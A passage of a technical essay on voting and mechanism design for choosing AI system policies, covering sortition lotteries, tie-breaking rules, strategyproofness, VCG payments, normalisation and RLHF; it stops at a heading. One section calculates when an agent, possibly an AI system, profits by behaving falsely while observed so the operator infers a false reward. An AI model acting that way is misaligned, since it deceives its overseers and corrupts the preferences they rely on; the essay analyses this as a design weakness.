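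Fixing each person's chance of selection still leaves the operator some discretion, because many lotteries over panels give the same individual chances. One lottery might never put two particular volunteers on the same panel, for example. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) remove this discretion by choosing the lottery with the highest entropy, a measure of randomness. There is always exactly one such lottery. If the quotas are the only constraints, it makes every valid panel equally likely.

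Drawing from this lottery is a counting problem. The algorithm counts how many ways a partly filled panel can be completed with the next volunteer and how many ways without, much as the table for knapsack selections does for each item. It then includes the volunteer with probability equal to the share of completions that contain them. Even finding one valid panel is NP-hard in general, but the algorithm succeeded in 78 of 86 real cases.

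There are usually far too many valid panels to publish, so organisers would publish a random selection. With a pool of 1,000 volunteers and a list of 10,000 panels, everyone's chance of being chosen is within 2.5 percentage points of its proper value with probability 99%. This accuracy assumes that the organisers draw the list only once. An organiser who privately drew 100 lists of 1,000 panels and published the one most favourable to a particular volunteer could raise that person's chance from 10% to about 12.4%. The lottery machines would still work correctly and nobody would notice, so the list also needs to be drawn using a public seed.

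The same method could make a vote over policies easier to inspect. The operator would run the whole procedure with 1,000 publicly drawn seeds, publish the 1,000 policies and draw one of them with lottery machines. In the example with independent samples, the list would contain about 500 compromises and 500 copies of "always a". Everyone would see before the draw that the outcome depended on sampling error, and could ask for a shared sample or a different rule.

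### Breaking ties

A tie-breaking rule can matter more than the voting rule it supplements. If the threshold in the example with 100 agents is lowered to α = 0.3, every agent approves every policy that plays a between 30% and 70% of the time. Breaking the tie by highest total return, as Alamdari and colleagues do, selects the policy that plays a 70% of the time, whereas breaking it by highest minimum return would select the one that plays a 50% of the time. As α falls towards zero, the agents approve nearly every policy, so the tie-break decides the outcome. Alamdari and colleagues note that their version of α-approval therefore approaches the rule that maximises total return.

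For finite lists, ties also occur inside the calculation. Ranked Pairs sorts the majority victories between pairs of options by margin. It accepts them one by one, from the largest margin down, but skips any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The winner is the option with no accepted defeat.

Suppose one voter ranks three options a, b, c, a second ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Majorities of two to one prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. The margins are equal, so they don't determine the order in which the victories are processed. The first two victories processed stand and the third drops out, so whoever sets the order can make any of the three options win.

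Equal margins are common in small groups. If five people rank 16 statements without ties, as in one of the Habermas machine's simulated elections, the 120 pairs of statements have only three possible margins (1, 3 and 5), so at least 40 pairs must have the same margin. The Schulze rule can still leave several statements tied for first place, even though it doesn't process pairs in sequence.

A fixed tie-breaking order, such as alphabetical order, favours some options before anyone votes. Parallel-universe tie-breaking avoids this by finding every option that wins under at least one order. For Ranked Pairs, deciding whether a given option is one of these winners is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution. Four options make six pairs and at most 720 orders, so a computer can try them all. With 40 tied pairs, there are too many orders to try,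 since their number has 48 digits.

The River method works like Ranked Pairs, except that it also skips a victory if the losing option already has an accepted defeat. Döring, Malanowski and Neubert (2026) prove in *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* that this extra rule makes it possible to find all the potential winners in polynomial time.

The extra condition gives an algorithm less to keep track of. Suppose x, z and d each beat y by a margin of 10, and no cycle prevents River from accepting any of these victories. The order decides which one River accepts, but y is defeated in every case. The algorithm can therefore rule y out and ignore all weaker victories over it. Ranked Pairs can accept several victories over y, and each may affect which later victories would complete a cycle.

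Döring and colleagues' algorithm goes through the margins once, from largest to smallest. It records which victories River accepts under every tie-breaking order, which it accepts only under some, and which options are certain to lose. For each potential winner, their proof constructs an order under which that option wins. An operator could publish these orders to show how much the tie-breaking mattered.

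If there are several potential winners, somebody still has to choose one. Drawing uniformly from the set brings back the problem of clones, since an option with a near-duplicate in the set gets two chances instead of one. Drawing the processing order at random gives each option a chance equal to the share of orders under which it wins. Computing those chances exactly could require counting orders, but the operator can hold the lottery without knowing them, by drawing one order publicly and running River once.

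## Misreported preferences under approximate and randomised rules

A public seed and a fixed list of options constrain the operator, but agents can still misreport their preferences. A rule is strategyproof if no agent can gain by doing so. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that only a dictatorship can be strategyproof if voters may rank the options in any order, at least three options can win, and the rule always picks a single winner without using chance. In a dictatorship, one fixed voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins.

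Rules that choose the winner by lottery allow one more possibility, random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and elects that voter's favourite. Gibbard showed in 1977 that, when voters are never indifferent between two options, this is the only strategyproof lottery that never elects an option if everyone prefers the same alternative to it, as Aziz, Brandt and Brill (2013) recount in *The Computational Complexity of Random Serial Dictatorship*.

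Neither theorem applies directly to policies, because agents can't rank policies arbitrarily. Returns are linear on the occupancy polytope, so an agent who likes two policies equally must like every mixture of them just as much. This restriction leaves agents fewer ways to misreport their preferences, so more rules might be strategyproof. Alamdari and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that a similar limit holds for policies.

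### A profitable lie in the triangle

The max-quantile rule is not strategyproof. In the three-action triangle, suppose agent 1 wants only a and agent 2 wants only b. If both report truthfully, the rule plays a and b half the time each, and both agents have quantile 3/4.

Now agent 1 falsely claims that c is worth half as much as a. Consider a policy that plays a with probability t, at least 1/2, and b the rest of the time. The share of the triangle that agent 1 appears to prefer to this policy is now 2(1−t)² instead of (1−t)², because policies that play c seem attractive to it. The share that agent 2 prefers is t². The rule makes the two shares equal, so

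t = √2/(1+√2) ≈ 0.586.

Agent 1 gains more by exaggerating further. The quantiles in the table are the true ones.

| Claimed value of c, if a is worth 1 | Probability of a | Agent 1's quantile | Agent 2's quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the truth) | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 0.75 | 65% | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 71% | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The rule itself creates the incentive to lie, and exact computation would not remove it. Near the even split, raising t by 0.001 raises agent 1's quantile by 0.001 and lowers agent 2's by the same amount. Errors of up to 0.001 in the operator's estimate for each agent therefore move the outcome by at most about 0.001, whereas the first lie in the table moves it by 0.086.

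Agent 1 needs some knowledge of agent 2 to benefit from the lie. If agent 2 wanted c instead of b, agent 1 would lower its own share from 50% to 41% by claiming that c is worth half as much as a. The lie can also fail if agent 2 lies too. If both agents claim that c is worth 0.6, the rule always plays c, and both get a true return of zero.

An operator might try to measure the incentive to misreport by searching for lies that benefit an agent. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review auctions that are trained as neural networks with a penalty for regret, which is the most an agent could gain by misreporting. The training program estimates regret by searching for the best lie. A weak search underestimates regret, so a mechanism can appear truthful when it isn't. In the triangle, an operator who tested only the claim that c is worth 0.5 would estimate agent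 1's possible gain at 0.086, but the best lies gain almost 0.207.

### Preferences inferred from behaviour

Alamdari and colleagues point out that manipulation would be harder if the operator inferred agents' rewards from their behaviour instead of asking for them. An agent would then have to act in a way that leads the operator to infer a false reward function that benefits the agent.

An agent that behaves falsely loses reward while the operator is watching, and one can estimate this loss for the triangle. Suppose the operator assumes that people choose an action of reward r with probability proportional to e^(4r). An honest agent 1 plays a 96% of the time and c 2% of the time. To make c look half as good as a, it would have to play a 87% of the time and c 12% of the time. It would then lose about 0.098 per decision during observation and gain 0.086 per decision once the system is running.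 The deception therefore raises its total reward if the system makes at least 1.14 times as many decisions as the operator observed.

An AI system may well run for much longer than the observation period, so what an agent gives up by acting against its preferences during that period is a weak deterrent if it knows how the operator infers rewards and what the other agents want. The deterrent disappears if the operator collects preferences by survey.

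### Payments and inexact optimisation

Economists often avoid the limits set by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by using payments. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, agents state how much each outcome is worth to them, and the operator picks the outcome with the highest total stated value. The operator then pays each agent the total value that the others stated for that outcome, minus an amount that doesn't depend on the agent's own report. Apart from that amount, the agent ends up with its own true value plus the others' stated values. An honest report makes the operator maximise this sum, so the agent can't gain by misreporting.

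This reasoning fails if the operator can't find the best outcome. Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, illustrate this with an auction in which a faulty algorithm gives the item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest price. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three are honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. If Alice instead bids $1.5 million, she wins at the same price. Bob would then want to bid less than Alice, and so on, so nobody has a bid that is best whatever the others do.

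Most approximation algorithms cause the same problem in less obvious ways, because an agent may be able to get a better outcome by misreporting its preferences. The exceptions are algorithms that optimise exactly over a limited range of outcomes, fixed before anyone reports. Nisan and Ronen prove that, for auctions of several items, these are essentially the only exceptions among mechanisms with VCG payments.

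Limiting the range of outcomes a mechanism can choose from can lead to poor results. For example, one fast and truthful auction gives all the items to whoever values the complete set most, even if every bidder wants a different item. Nisan and Ronen show that every truthful mechanism of this type either finds the optimum or sometimes fails to give an item to the only agent who wants it.

For policies, the operator can often avoid the problem, because a linear program finds the policy with the highest total return exactly. Without such a program, the operator could draw 1,000 random policies before hearing any reports, then choose exactly the best of them. With VCG payments, agents would have no incentive to misreport, however unrepresentative the sample was. But the chosen policy could be much worse than the best possible one. In the 243-state system, if every agent wanted the system to accept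 every request, the best of 1,000 random policies would typically accept only 56% of the time.

### Paying for influence over a reply

A language model's replies have no linear program, so fixing a sample in advance is more useful there. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, propose a mechanism for advertisers who want to influence a chatbot's answer:

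1. A language model writes M candidate replies.
2. Each advertiser reports its reward for each candidate.
3. The mechanism draws reply j with probability proportional to w_j·exp(R_j/τ). R_j is the sum of the reported rewards. The weight w_j corrects for differences between the model that wrote the candidates and a reference model that serves the user, and a larger τ keeps the result closer to the reference model.

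The payments are set so that an honest advertiser's expected benefit, after paying, is

τ·log Σ q_j·exp(r_j/τ),

where r_j is its reward for reply j and q_j is the probability that reply j would have had without it.

Suppose there are two candidate replies, equally likely without the advertiser, and τ = 1. The advertiser's reward is 1 for the first reply and 0 for the second. If it reports these rewards truthfully, the first reply has probability 0.73, the payment is 0.11 and the net benefit is 0.62. If it claims a reward of 2 for the first reply, the probability rises to 0.88, but the payment rises to 0.33 and the net benefit falls to 0.55.

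Soumalias and colleagues prove that honest reporting is optimal for advertisers given any fixed set of candidate replies, even a small and unrepresentative one. They reject VCG because it would require optimising over all possible replies, but their mechanism is equivalent to VCG over a smaller range. For fixed candidates, the lottery in step 3 exactly maximises the expected total reward minus a penalty for departing from the weights w_j. Each advertiser's net benefit is the amount by which that advertiser raises this maximum. The mechanism therefore meets Nisan and Ronen's condition of exact optimisation over a range fixed in advance.

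However, the range is not quite fixed in the version that works best. If the reference model writes the candidates, it hardly ever mentions the advertisers. In tests with 50 questions and two advertisers each, generating up to 20 such candidates did not raise the advertisers' rewards. Soumalias and colleagues therefore added a description of each advertiser, supplied by the advertiser, to the prompt, and 20 candidates then came close to the estimated ideal. They want the descriptions to be factual and easy to verify, but an advertiser can still choose which facts to mention. The proof covers false reports of rewards for given candidates, but not attempts to influence which candidates the model writes.

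Charging for influence makes sense in advertising, but in a public decision about an AI system's behaviour it would give richer people more influence. It would also require measuring rewards in a common currency, which quantiles were meant to avoid.

### Lotteries that limit the gain

Without payments, an operator can settle for making lies nearly useless. Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar's exponential mechanism, from 2007, does this by choosing at random and favouring options with high scores. For Borda count over policies, it would draw a policy π from the polytope with density proportional to

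exp(ε·Borda(π)/2).

An agent who changes its report changes every policy's score by at most 1. Each policy's weight and the total weight therefore change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so each policy's probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε. If an agent's satisfaction lies between 0 and 1, a lie can raise its expected satisfaction by at most e^ε − 1, or about 1% when ε = 0.01. This holds whatever the agent knows about the other agents.

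The same limit applies to the influence of honest reports, so the mechanism needs many agents. If all agents have the same preferences and ε = 0.01, the average quantile of the chosen policy is barely above 0.5 with ten agents, 0.81 with 1,000 and 0.998 with 100,000. Even 0.998 can be disappointing, since in the 243-state system it means accepting only 55% of the requests that everyone wants accepted. Mediocre policies are so numerous that the mechanism is more likely to choose one of them than one of the few good ones.

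In 2011 Eleanor Birrell and Rafael Pass showed that approximately strategyproof lotteries can approximate any deterministic voting rule. One way to build such a lottery for a finite list of options is to find the smallest number of ballots, k, that would have to change for each option to win, and give the option a weight of e^(−εk/2). A single voter changes each k by at most one, so the bound on the gain from lying is the same as before. With 1,000 options and ε = 0.01, there is at least a 95% chance that the lottery picks an option that could win with a change of about 2,000 ballots or fewer. That is 2% of the ballots in an electorate of 100,000, but more than all the ballots in an electorate of 1,000, where the bound therefore guarantees nothing.

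Ariel Procaccia proved in 2010 that when there are many options, no exactly strategyproof lottery can guarantee much more than half of the maximum Borda score on average. As with policies, an option picked at random already gets at least half on average. Procaccia's result concerns arbitrary rankings of a finite list, so it doesn't directly limit rules for policies.

### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship is easy to run on policies. The operator draws an agent at random and uses a linear program to find the best policy for that agent. Lying can't help an agent, because its report matters only if the operator draws that agent, and the agent then gets the best policy according to its report.

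The operator can avoid the random draw by averaging the occupancies of all the agents' best policies. The average is also in the polytope, and the corresponding policy gives each agent exactly its expected return from the lottery. In the triangle, with one agent for a and one for b, this policy is the even mix of a and b. Agent 1's false claim about c doesn't change the mix, and neither does listing b a hundred times.

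The averaged rule always gives the same policy for the same reports and is not a dictatorship, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem can't carry over to policies unchanged. But the averaged policy can be a poor compromise. Suppose agent 1 has reward 1 for a, 0.9 for c and 0 for b, and agent 2 has reward 1 for b, 0.9 for c and 0 for a. Random dictatorship never plays c and gives each agent an expected return of 0.5, while always playing c would give both of them 0.9.

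In systems with one state and at least three actions, the only strategyproof rules that can avoid such losses are dictatorships. A policy in these systems is a lottery over actions, and agents compare lotteries by expected reward. Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that, in this setting, the only strategyproof rules that respect a unanimous favourite are random dictatorships, in which agents may have unequal chances of being the dictator. If two or more agents have a chance, the result need not be Pareto-optimal, as an example like the last one shows. Only ordinary dictatorships can therefore be both strategyproof and Pareto-optimal, so the conjecture of Alamdari and colleagues is true in these systems for Pareto-optimal rules, the kind they study.

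Random dictatorship is harder to analyse when an agent's favourite policies are tied. For example, an agent who cares about only one of five warehouses may have many optimal policies. Random serial dictatorship lets the agents take turns in random order, and each one keeps only the options it likes best among those that remain. When the options are policies, this takes one linear program per agent.

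Aziz and colleagues prove that computing the resulting probabilities is #P-complete, even if each agent only divides the options into good and bad. They start from the problem of counting the ways to choose a given number of sets that together cover a list of elements. Each element becomes an option, and they add one more option, a. Each set becomes an agent who dislikes the elements in it and likes everything else equally. The remaining agents, the opponents, prefer every element to a. If an opponent has a turn while any element remains, that opponent eliminates a. Option a therefore wins only if the agents before the first opponent have eliminated every element, so that their sets form a cover. The number of orders in which a wins thus depends on the number of covers of each size, and varying the number of opponents gives enough equations to solve for those numbers.

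This result extends to policies because the options can be the actions of a system with one state. Averaging the outcomes of all possible orders into a single policy is therefore #P-hard in general. The operator can run the lottery once without knowing the probabilities, or estimate them by sampling orders. Checking whether an option on a finite list has any chance of being chosen is also easy. *Parametrized Algorithms for Random Serial Dictatorship* (Aziz and Mestre, 2014) gives algorithms that compute the exact probabilities efficiently when there are few types of agent or few options.

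### Voting on each decision separately

Systems with several states allow more strategyproof rules. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a model that answers queries by choosing between two options. Each option has a list of numerical features, and an agent's utility is a weighted sum of them. The model's impact is

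ψ = average over queries of (p − 1/2)·(features of option 1 − features of option 2),

where p is the probability that the model chooses option 1. An agent's welfare, compared with choosing at random, is a weighted sum of the coordinates of ψ. The possible impacts form a convex set, which is a polytope if there are finitely many queries. This impact space plays much the same role as the occupancy polytope.

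Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rule is strategyproof if it settles every query by a separate vote in which more support for an option never lowers its probability. A vote on one query doesn't affect any other, so an agent can't gain by voting against the option it prefers. Exaggerating a preference doesn't help either, because the rule uses only which option each agent prefers.

Random dictatorship belongs to this family. It chooses each option with a probability equal to the share of agents who prefer it, or a weighted share if some agents are more likely to be picked as dictator than others. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single setting of the model's parameters can give every agent the same expected welfare as this lottery, or come arbitrarily close. They also connect the family to standard training on pooled human labels, which produces a model with the same impact as a vote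 on each query if labellers choose without noise and the training queries match those in deployment.

Majority voting works the same way for policies when actions don't affect later states. In the 243-state system, the operator could hold a separate majority vote in each state on whether to accept or refuse. This rule is strategyproof, deterministic and not a dictatorship. If actions affect later states, the argument fails, because an agent's best action in one state can depend on how the vote goes in another.

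Separate votes ignore how much agents care. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of request and three agents. Agent 1 gains 10 points whenever the system accepts a request of the first kind and loses 1 point whenever it accepts any other. Agent 2 has the same preferences about the second kind, and agent 3 about the third.

| Rule | Chance of accepting each kind | Each agent's return |
|---|---|---|
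| Majority vote on each kind | 0 | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | 1/3 | 0.89 |
| Accept everything | 1 | 2.67 |

For each kind of request, two of the three agents vote to refuse, so the system refuses everything, although all three would prefer it to accept everything. The max-quantile rule would accept everything if the agents reported honestly. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that random dictatorship can lose a share of total welfare arbitrarily close to 100%. In their worst case, a small group with very strong preferences opposes a large majority with weak ones.

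Such cases did not arise in their data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model replies, where random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare. But some of the 2,387 people who compared replies still did worse than if the model had chosen at random. The calculations used fitted preferences and assumed that the features captured everything people cared about.

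### Hardness as a shield

A manipulable rule might still be safe in practice if finding a profitable lie were too difficult. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed this defence in 1989. They described a voting rule whose winner is easy to compute, but for which it is NP-hard to find a ballot that makes a given candidate win, even for a voter who knows all the other ballots. They also showed that many common rules lack this protection. Under Borda count, a voter can put the preferred candidate first and then fill each remaining place with any candidate who would not overtake it from there, and if this fails, no other ballot would make the preferred candidate win.

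NP-hardness protects only against an attacker who needs a method that works every time. Nisan and Ronen object on this ground that manipulations may be easy to find in typical cases. In the triangle, agent 1 could find a lie that helped it by trying a few values for c. In a larger system, an agent that knew what the others had reported could run the operator's published code on many false reports. An operator who publishes preferences so that outsiders can check the result should therefore collect all reports before revealing any.

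Large electorates can further weaken the protection that computational hardness gives against manipulation. *Continuous Computational Social Choice* (Koutecký, Melissinos et al., 2026) studies bribery, in which an outsider pays voters to change their ballots. It replaces individual voters with a continuous population divided into types, so the attacker can bribe any fraction of a type. The cheapest attack is then the solution to a linear program with a variable for every type and every ranking its members could adopt.

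This program is large, since ten candidates can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways. But an algorithm can solve it without listing every ranking if it can quickly find the most cost-effective one to add next. Koutecký and colleagues show that this approach solves the whole attack in polynomial time under Borda count when every swap of two neighbouring candidates on a ballot costs the same. The same problem is NP-hard with individual voters.

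The continuous model allows fractions of voters, but rounding them to whole numbers usually matters little in a large electorate, such as one of 100,000. With τ types and m candidates, some cheapest attack in the model uses at most τ + m − 1 combinations of type and new ranking, so at most that many numbers need rounding.

Some attacks remain hard in the continuous model. If the price of a swap can depend on which candidates it involves, bribery under Borda count is still NP-hard, even when only one type of voter accepts bribes. Attacks on Kemeny's rule, which selects the ranking that disagrees least with the voters' rankings, are also still hard, but the operator must solve an NP-hard problem to find the winner.

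## Adding normalised rewards instead of comparing ranks

Quantiles remove the arbitrary scale of each agent's rewards by turning returns into ranks. An operator can also remove the scale directly. Range normalisation rescales each agent's return so that its worst policy earns 0 and its best earns 1:

u_i(x) = (J_i(x) − min J_i) / (max J_i − min J_i).

The operator then chooses the policy with the highest sum of the u_i. Because return is linear on the occupancy polytope, one linear program finds an agent's minimum return, another finds its maximum, and a final one maximises the sum. For ten agents, this takes 21 linear programs and doesn't require computing volumes or random sampling. Agents who are indifferent between all policies are excluded from the sum.

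Doubling an agent's rewards doubles the top and bottom of the fraction, and any constant added to them cancels out, so neither changes the normalised reward. In the single-warehouse example, never inspecting won with raw rewards. With normalised rewards, inspecting only when the warehouse is faulty gives the neighbours 3/8 and the owner 3/4. The total is 9/8, compared with 1 for inspecting every day or never. The arbitrary scale of rewards is therefore not a sufficient reason to compute volumes.

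In their warehouse experiment, Alamdari and colleagues compared voting rules only with sums and minimums of raw returns, so the experiment doesn't show whether rules based on volumes are fairer than a sum of normalised returns.

Raw sums might also do better with more agents. *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) shows that in a large population with certain statistical regularities, even very noisy comparisons between people's utilities can identify a nearly optimal choice. Ten agents are too few to rely on this result. The errors also wouldn't average out if people with inflated rewards tended to want the same thing.

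### The case for equal ranges

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group's preferences follow expected utility theory and respect unanimous preferences, the group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues use this theorem to justify weighted sums in AI alignment, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Dhillon and Mertens showed that only one rule satisfies weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms. It scales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, then adds them.

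The main axiom they weakened is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which in its common form requires a group's choice between two options to depend only on how each member ranks those two. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, argue against it with an example by the economist David Pearce. Four of five children prefer x to y because x gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that only y would cure. The rankings of x and y favour x four to one, and only a comparison with other options, such as one in which a different child dies, reveals how unequal the stakes are.

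Peitler and Schlag replace this axiom with a narrower one, under which an option outside the menu cannot affect the ranking if every agent likes it exactly as much as some mixture of the other options. Together with expected utility, unanimity and equal treatment of agents, this axiom leads to sums of range-normalised utilities, provided there are at least 2n + 4 options for n agents. The ranges cover all conceivable options, but in a variant of the axioms they cover only the options currently available.

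In a system with one state, a policy is a lottery over actions, so the theorem applies with the actions as options. With more states, the options would be deterministic policies, but reward functions can't produce every possible ranking of them, so the proof doesn't directly rule out other methods.

The agents in these models assign the same probabilities. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) derives a similar rule for people who also disagree about the facts. The rule averages their beliefs and adds their utilities after rescaling each person's utilities to the same range.

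Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, present equal ranges as an ethical assumption. Their rule treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being. An agent who barely cares about the outcome therefore gets as wide a range as one whose life depends on it. If the operator infers rewards from behaviour, a nearly indifferent agent's range may consist mostly of estimation error, which rescaling magnifies, as does converting rewards to quantiles.

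### How an unused option can decide the result

Suppose there is one state with two actions. Agent 1 gets a reward of 1 for a and 0 for b, and agent 2 gets the reverse. The normalised returns add up to 1 under every policy, so all policies tie. Now the operator adds an action c, which gives agent 1 a reward of 0 and agent 2 a reward of -9.

| Action | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward | Agent 2, normalised | Normalised sum |
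|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | −9 | 0 | 0 |

Agent 2's reward range has grown from 1 to 10, so b's normalised advantage over a has shrunk from 1 to 0.1. The winning policy always plays a and never uses c.

Arrow called range normalisation "extremely unsatisfactory" for this reason in 1951, as Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) recount in *Quantifying Inefficiency*. The axioms of Peitler and Schlag permit the effect, because agent 2 likes every mixture of a and b better than c. Agent 1 might care as little as agent 2 about the difference between a and b, and seem to care more only because the list contains nothing that it finds terrible. This weakens the argument that c usefully shows how little agent 2 loses from a compared with what it could lose.

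Gonczarowski and Segev measure each agent's range only over Pareto-optimal options. Both agents prefer a to c, so c no longer counts and the tie returns. This protection is fragile, because if agent 1's reward for c were 1.01, c would be agent 1's favourite and so Pareto-optimal, and the rule would again always play a.

Frontier ranges are also harder to compute. With two agents, an agent's lowest return on the frontier is its return under the policy that is best for the other agent, with ties broken in the first agent's favour. This shortcut can fail with more agents, and a single linear program can't search the frontier for the minimum because the frontier is generally not convex.

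Agent 2 could cancel the effect of c by claiming that a is just as bad as c. In *comparing utilities*, Demski expects agents to take such exaggeration to extremes under range normalisation. Each agent would report 1 for every option above some threshold and 0 for the rest, which would turn the sum into an approval vote.

### Equal variances

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, propose giving every agent's utilities the same variance instead of the same range. They focus on a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but they also intend the method for comparisons between people.

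In their main example against equal ranges, Sophie has 99% confidence in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. With equal ranges, a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie shouldn't lie to a murderer even to save her family.

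Something similar can happen with policies. In the 243-state system, suppose agent 1 cares only that the system refuses in one particular state. The other agents want it to accept in every state and care about all states equally. Accepting in the disputed state lowers agent 1's return by its entire range but raises each other agent's return by only 1/243 of its range, so with equal ranges, more than 243 of them are needed to outweigh agent 1. With equal variances, 16 are enough, because across random policies, agent 1's return varies over its whole range while the others' returns stay close to the middle of theirs.

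Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want each theory or person to have "equal say", which they define in two ways. In the first, they treat a utility function as a point with one coordinate per option and measure its distance from complete indifference. Using straight-line distance leads to equal variances, but using the largest difference on any single coordinate leads to equal ranges. In the second, they measure how much an agent would expect to gain from a tiny increase in its weight, which again leads to equal variances. They tentatively conclude that variance is the best choice.

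Variance depends on how likely each option is, so the operator needs a distribution over policies, just as for quantiles, but variance is much easier to compute. In the 243-state system, where agent i gets a reward of w_s for accepting in state s, the variance of its return is exactly Σ w_s² / (12 × 243²), while computing an exact quantile is #P-hard. For a general polytope, the operator can estimate variances by sampling. If returns are roughly bell-shaped, 5,000 independent random policies give each standard deviation with a typical error of 1%. Rare policies at the top of the ranking hardly affect the estimate. The operator can also use the same sample to estimate the covariances between occupancies, and from these calculate the variance for any agent who joins later.

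Small errors can still change the outcome. A linear program over a polytope always has a maximum at a corner, so if two corners nearly tie, a 1% error in one agent's weight may move the result from one to the other. The total would stay close to the best possible, but individual agents could gain or lose a lot. Normalising to equal ranges can produce the same jumps, though not from sampling error.

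Scaling each agent's rewards to equal variance does little to reduce the distortion from unused options. In the example with action c, agent 1's preference between a and b counts 9.5 times as much as agent 2's, compared with 10 times under equal ranges. Duplicating an action also changes the agents' weights. If three agents each want a different one of three actions, listing b twice lowers the weight of b's supporter by 13% relative to the others, so b loses what was a three-way tie.

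Variance normalisation penalises agents who report only extreme values, because such reports have a high variance. According to Demski, it is strategyproof if everyone shares the same beliefs about how likely each outcome is. But Demski also reports a voting theorist's warning that it leads to particularly bad strategic voting in practice. The guarantee can't extend to agents who know the other reports. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no Pareto-optimal normalisation is immune to lying unless it is dictatorial.

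Both kinds of normalisation can fail when the operator normalises each decision separately. In the earlier example with three kinds of request, normalising separately for each kind makes every preference count as one vote, so the system refuses everything, as it does under majority voting. Normalising once over the whole polytope makes it accept everything, which all three agents prefer. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* raises a similar objection to variance normalisation, which can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that separate normalisation can also lead to cycles, in which a is chosen over b, b over c and c over a.

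### Maximin and Nash welfare

If 51 of 100 agents want a and 49 want b, maximising the sum always plays a under either normalisation. An operator who wants a compromise can instead maximise the lowest return. This rule, called maximin, takes one linear program, which maximises z subject to J_i(x) ≥ z for every agent. With raw returns, the result changes if an agent's rewards are doubled or shifted by a constant. Normalising the ranges first prevents this, and the rule then plays a and b equally often. As with the max-quantile rule, the result does not depend on how many agents are on each side.

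Nash welfare multiplies the agents' returns, each measured from a zero point. In the same example, with each agent's worst policy as its zero, the product is highest when the system plays action a 51% of the time. Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms of the returns, which is concave, so convex optimisation can find the best policy efficiently to any desired precision. Doubling an agent's rewards doubles every policy's product, so the same policy wins, but moving the zero point can change the winner.

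The warehouse experiment scored its rules partly by the geometric mean of the normalised returns. Maximising Nash welfare, with each agent's worst policy scored as zero, maximises this mean, so it would have done at least as well on this measure as all six tested rules in every instance. It also needs no volume estimates. It might still have distributed returns less equally than the max-quantile rule.

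Maximin and Nash welfare are easy to compute only because policies can randomise. Suppose each state has a whole-number weight, the policy chooses which of two agents gets that weight, and the next state is random. A deterministic policy can treat the agents equally only if the weights split into two groups with the same total. Checking whether such a split exists is NP-hard, so both rules are NP-hard for deterministic policies. Maximising a sum doesn't have this problem, because some deterministic policy always achieves the highest sum.

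The next table returns to the two agents who disagree about a and b, before and after the operator adds c.

| Rule | What the operator computes for n agents | Share of a without c | Share of a with c | Can duplicate actions matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal ranges | 2n + 1 linear programs | Any (tie) | 100% | No |
| Sum, equal variances | Variances, then a linear program | Any (tie) | 100% | Yes |
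| Borda count | Quantiles, then an NP-hard search | Any (tie) | 91% | Yes |
| Max-quantile | Quantiles, then a series of linear programs | 50% | 76% | Yes |
| Maximin, equal ranges | 2n + 1 linear programs | 50% | 91% | No |
| Nash welfare, worst policy as zero | n linear programs, then a convex program | 50% | 100% | No |

Quantiles only partly protect against c. Most policies in the enlarged polytope play c often enough that agent 2 ranks them below almost any mixture of a and b, so its quantile is high even when the system mostly plays a.

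Nash welfare can avoid the effect if its zero point is a fixed default policy, such as whatever happens if the agents fail to agree. If the default is worth −1 to each agent, the rule plays policy a half the time whether or not c is on the list. But the result then depends heavily on the default. If the default is c itself, the rule always plays a.

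## Training language models on pairwise comparisons

Developers already use a computationally easier substitute for voting over policies, although they seldom call it voting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to write responses with high predicted rewards. This procedure doesn't require anyone to measure a volume or decide which groups to satisfy.

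The usual reward model assumes that an annotator prefers response y to response z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1+e^(−t)). Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. If y's reward is higher by 1, the annotator prefers y 73% of the time. The model suits annotators who share one opinion and sometimes make mistakes, but when annotators disagree, it acts as a voting rule.

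### Why rewards follow the Borda score

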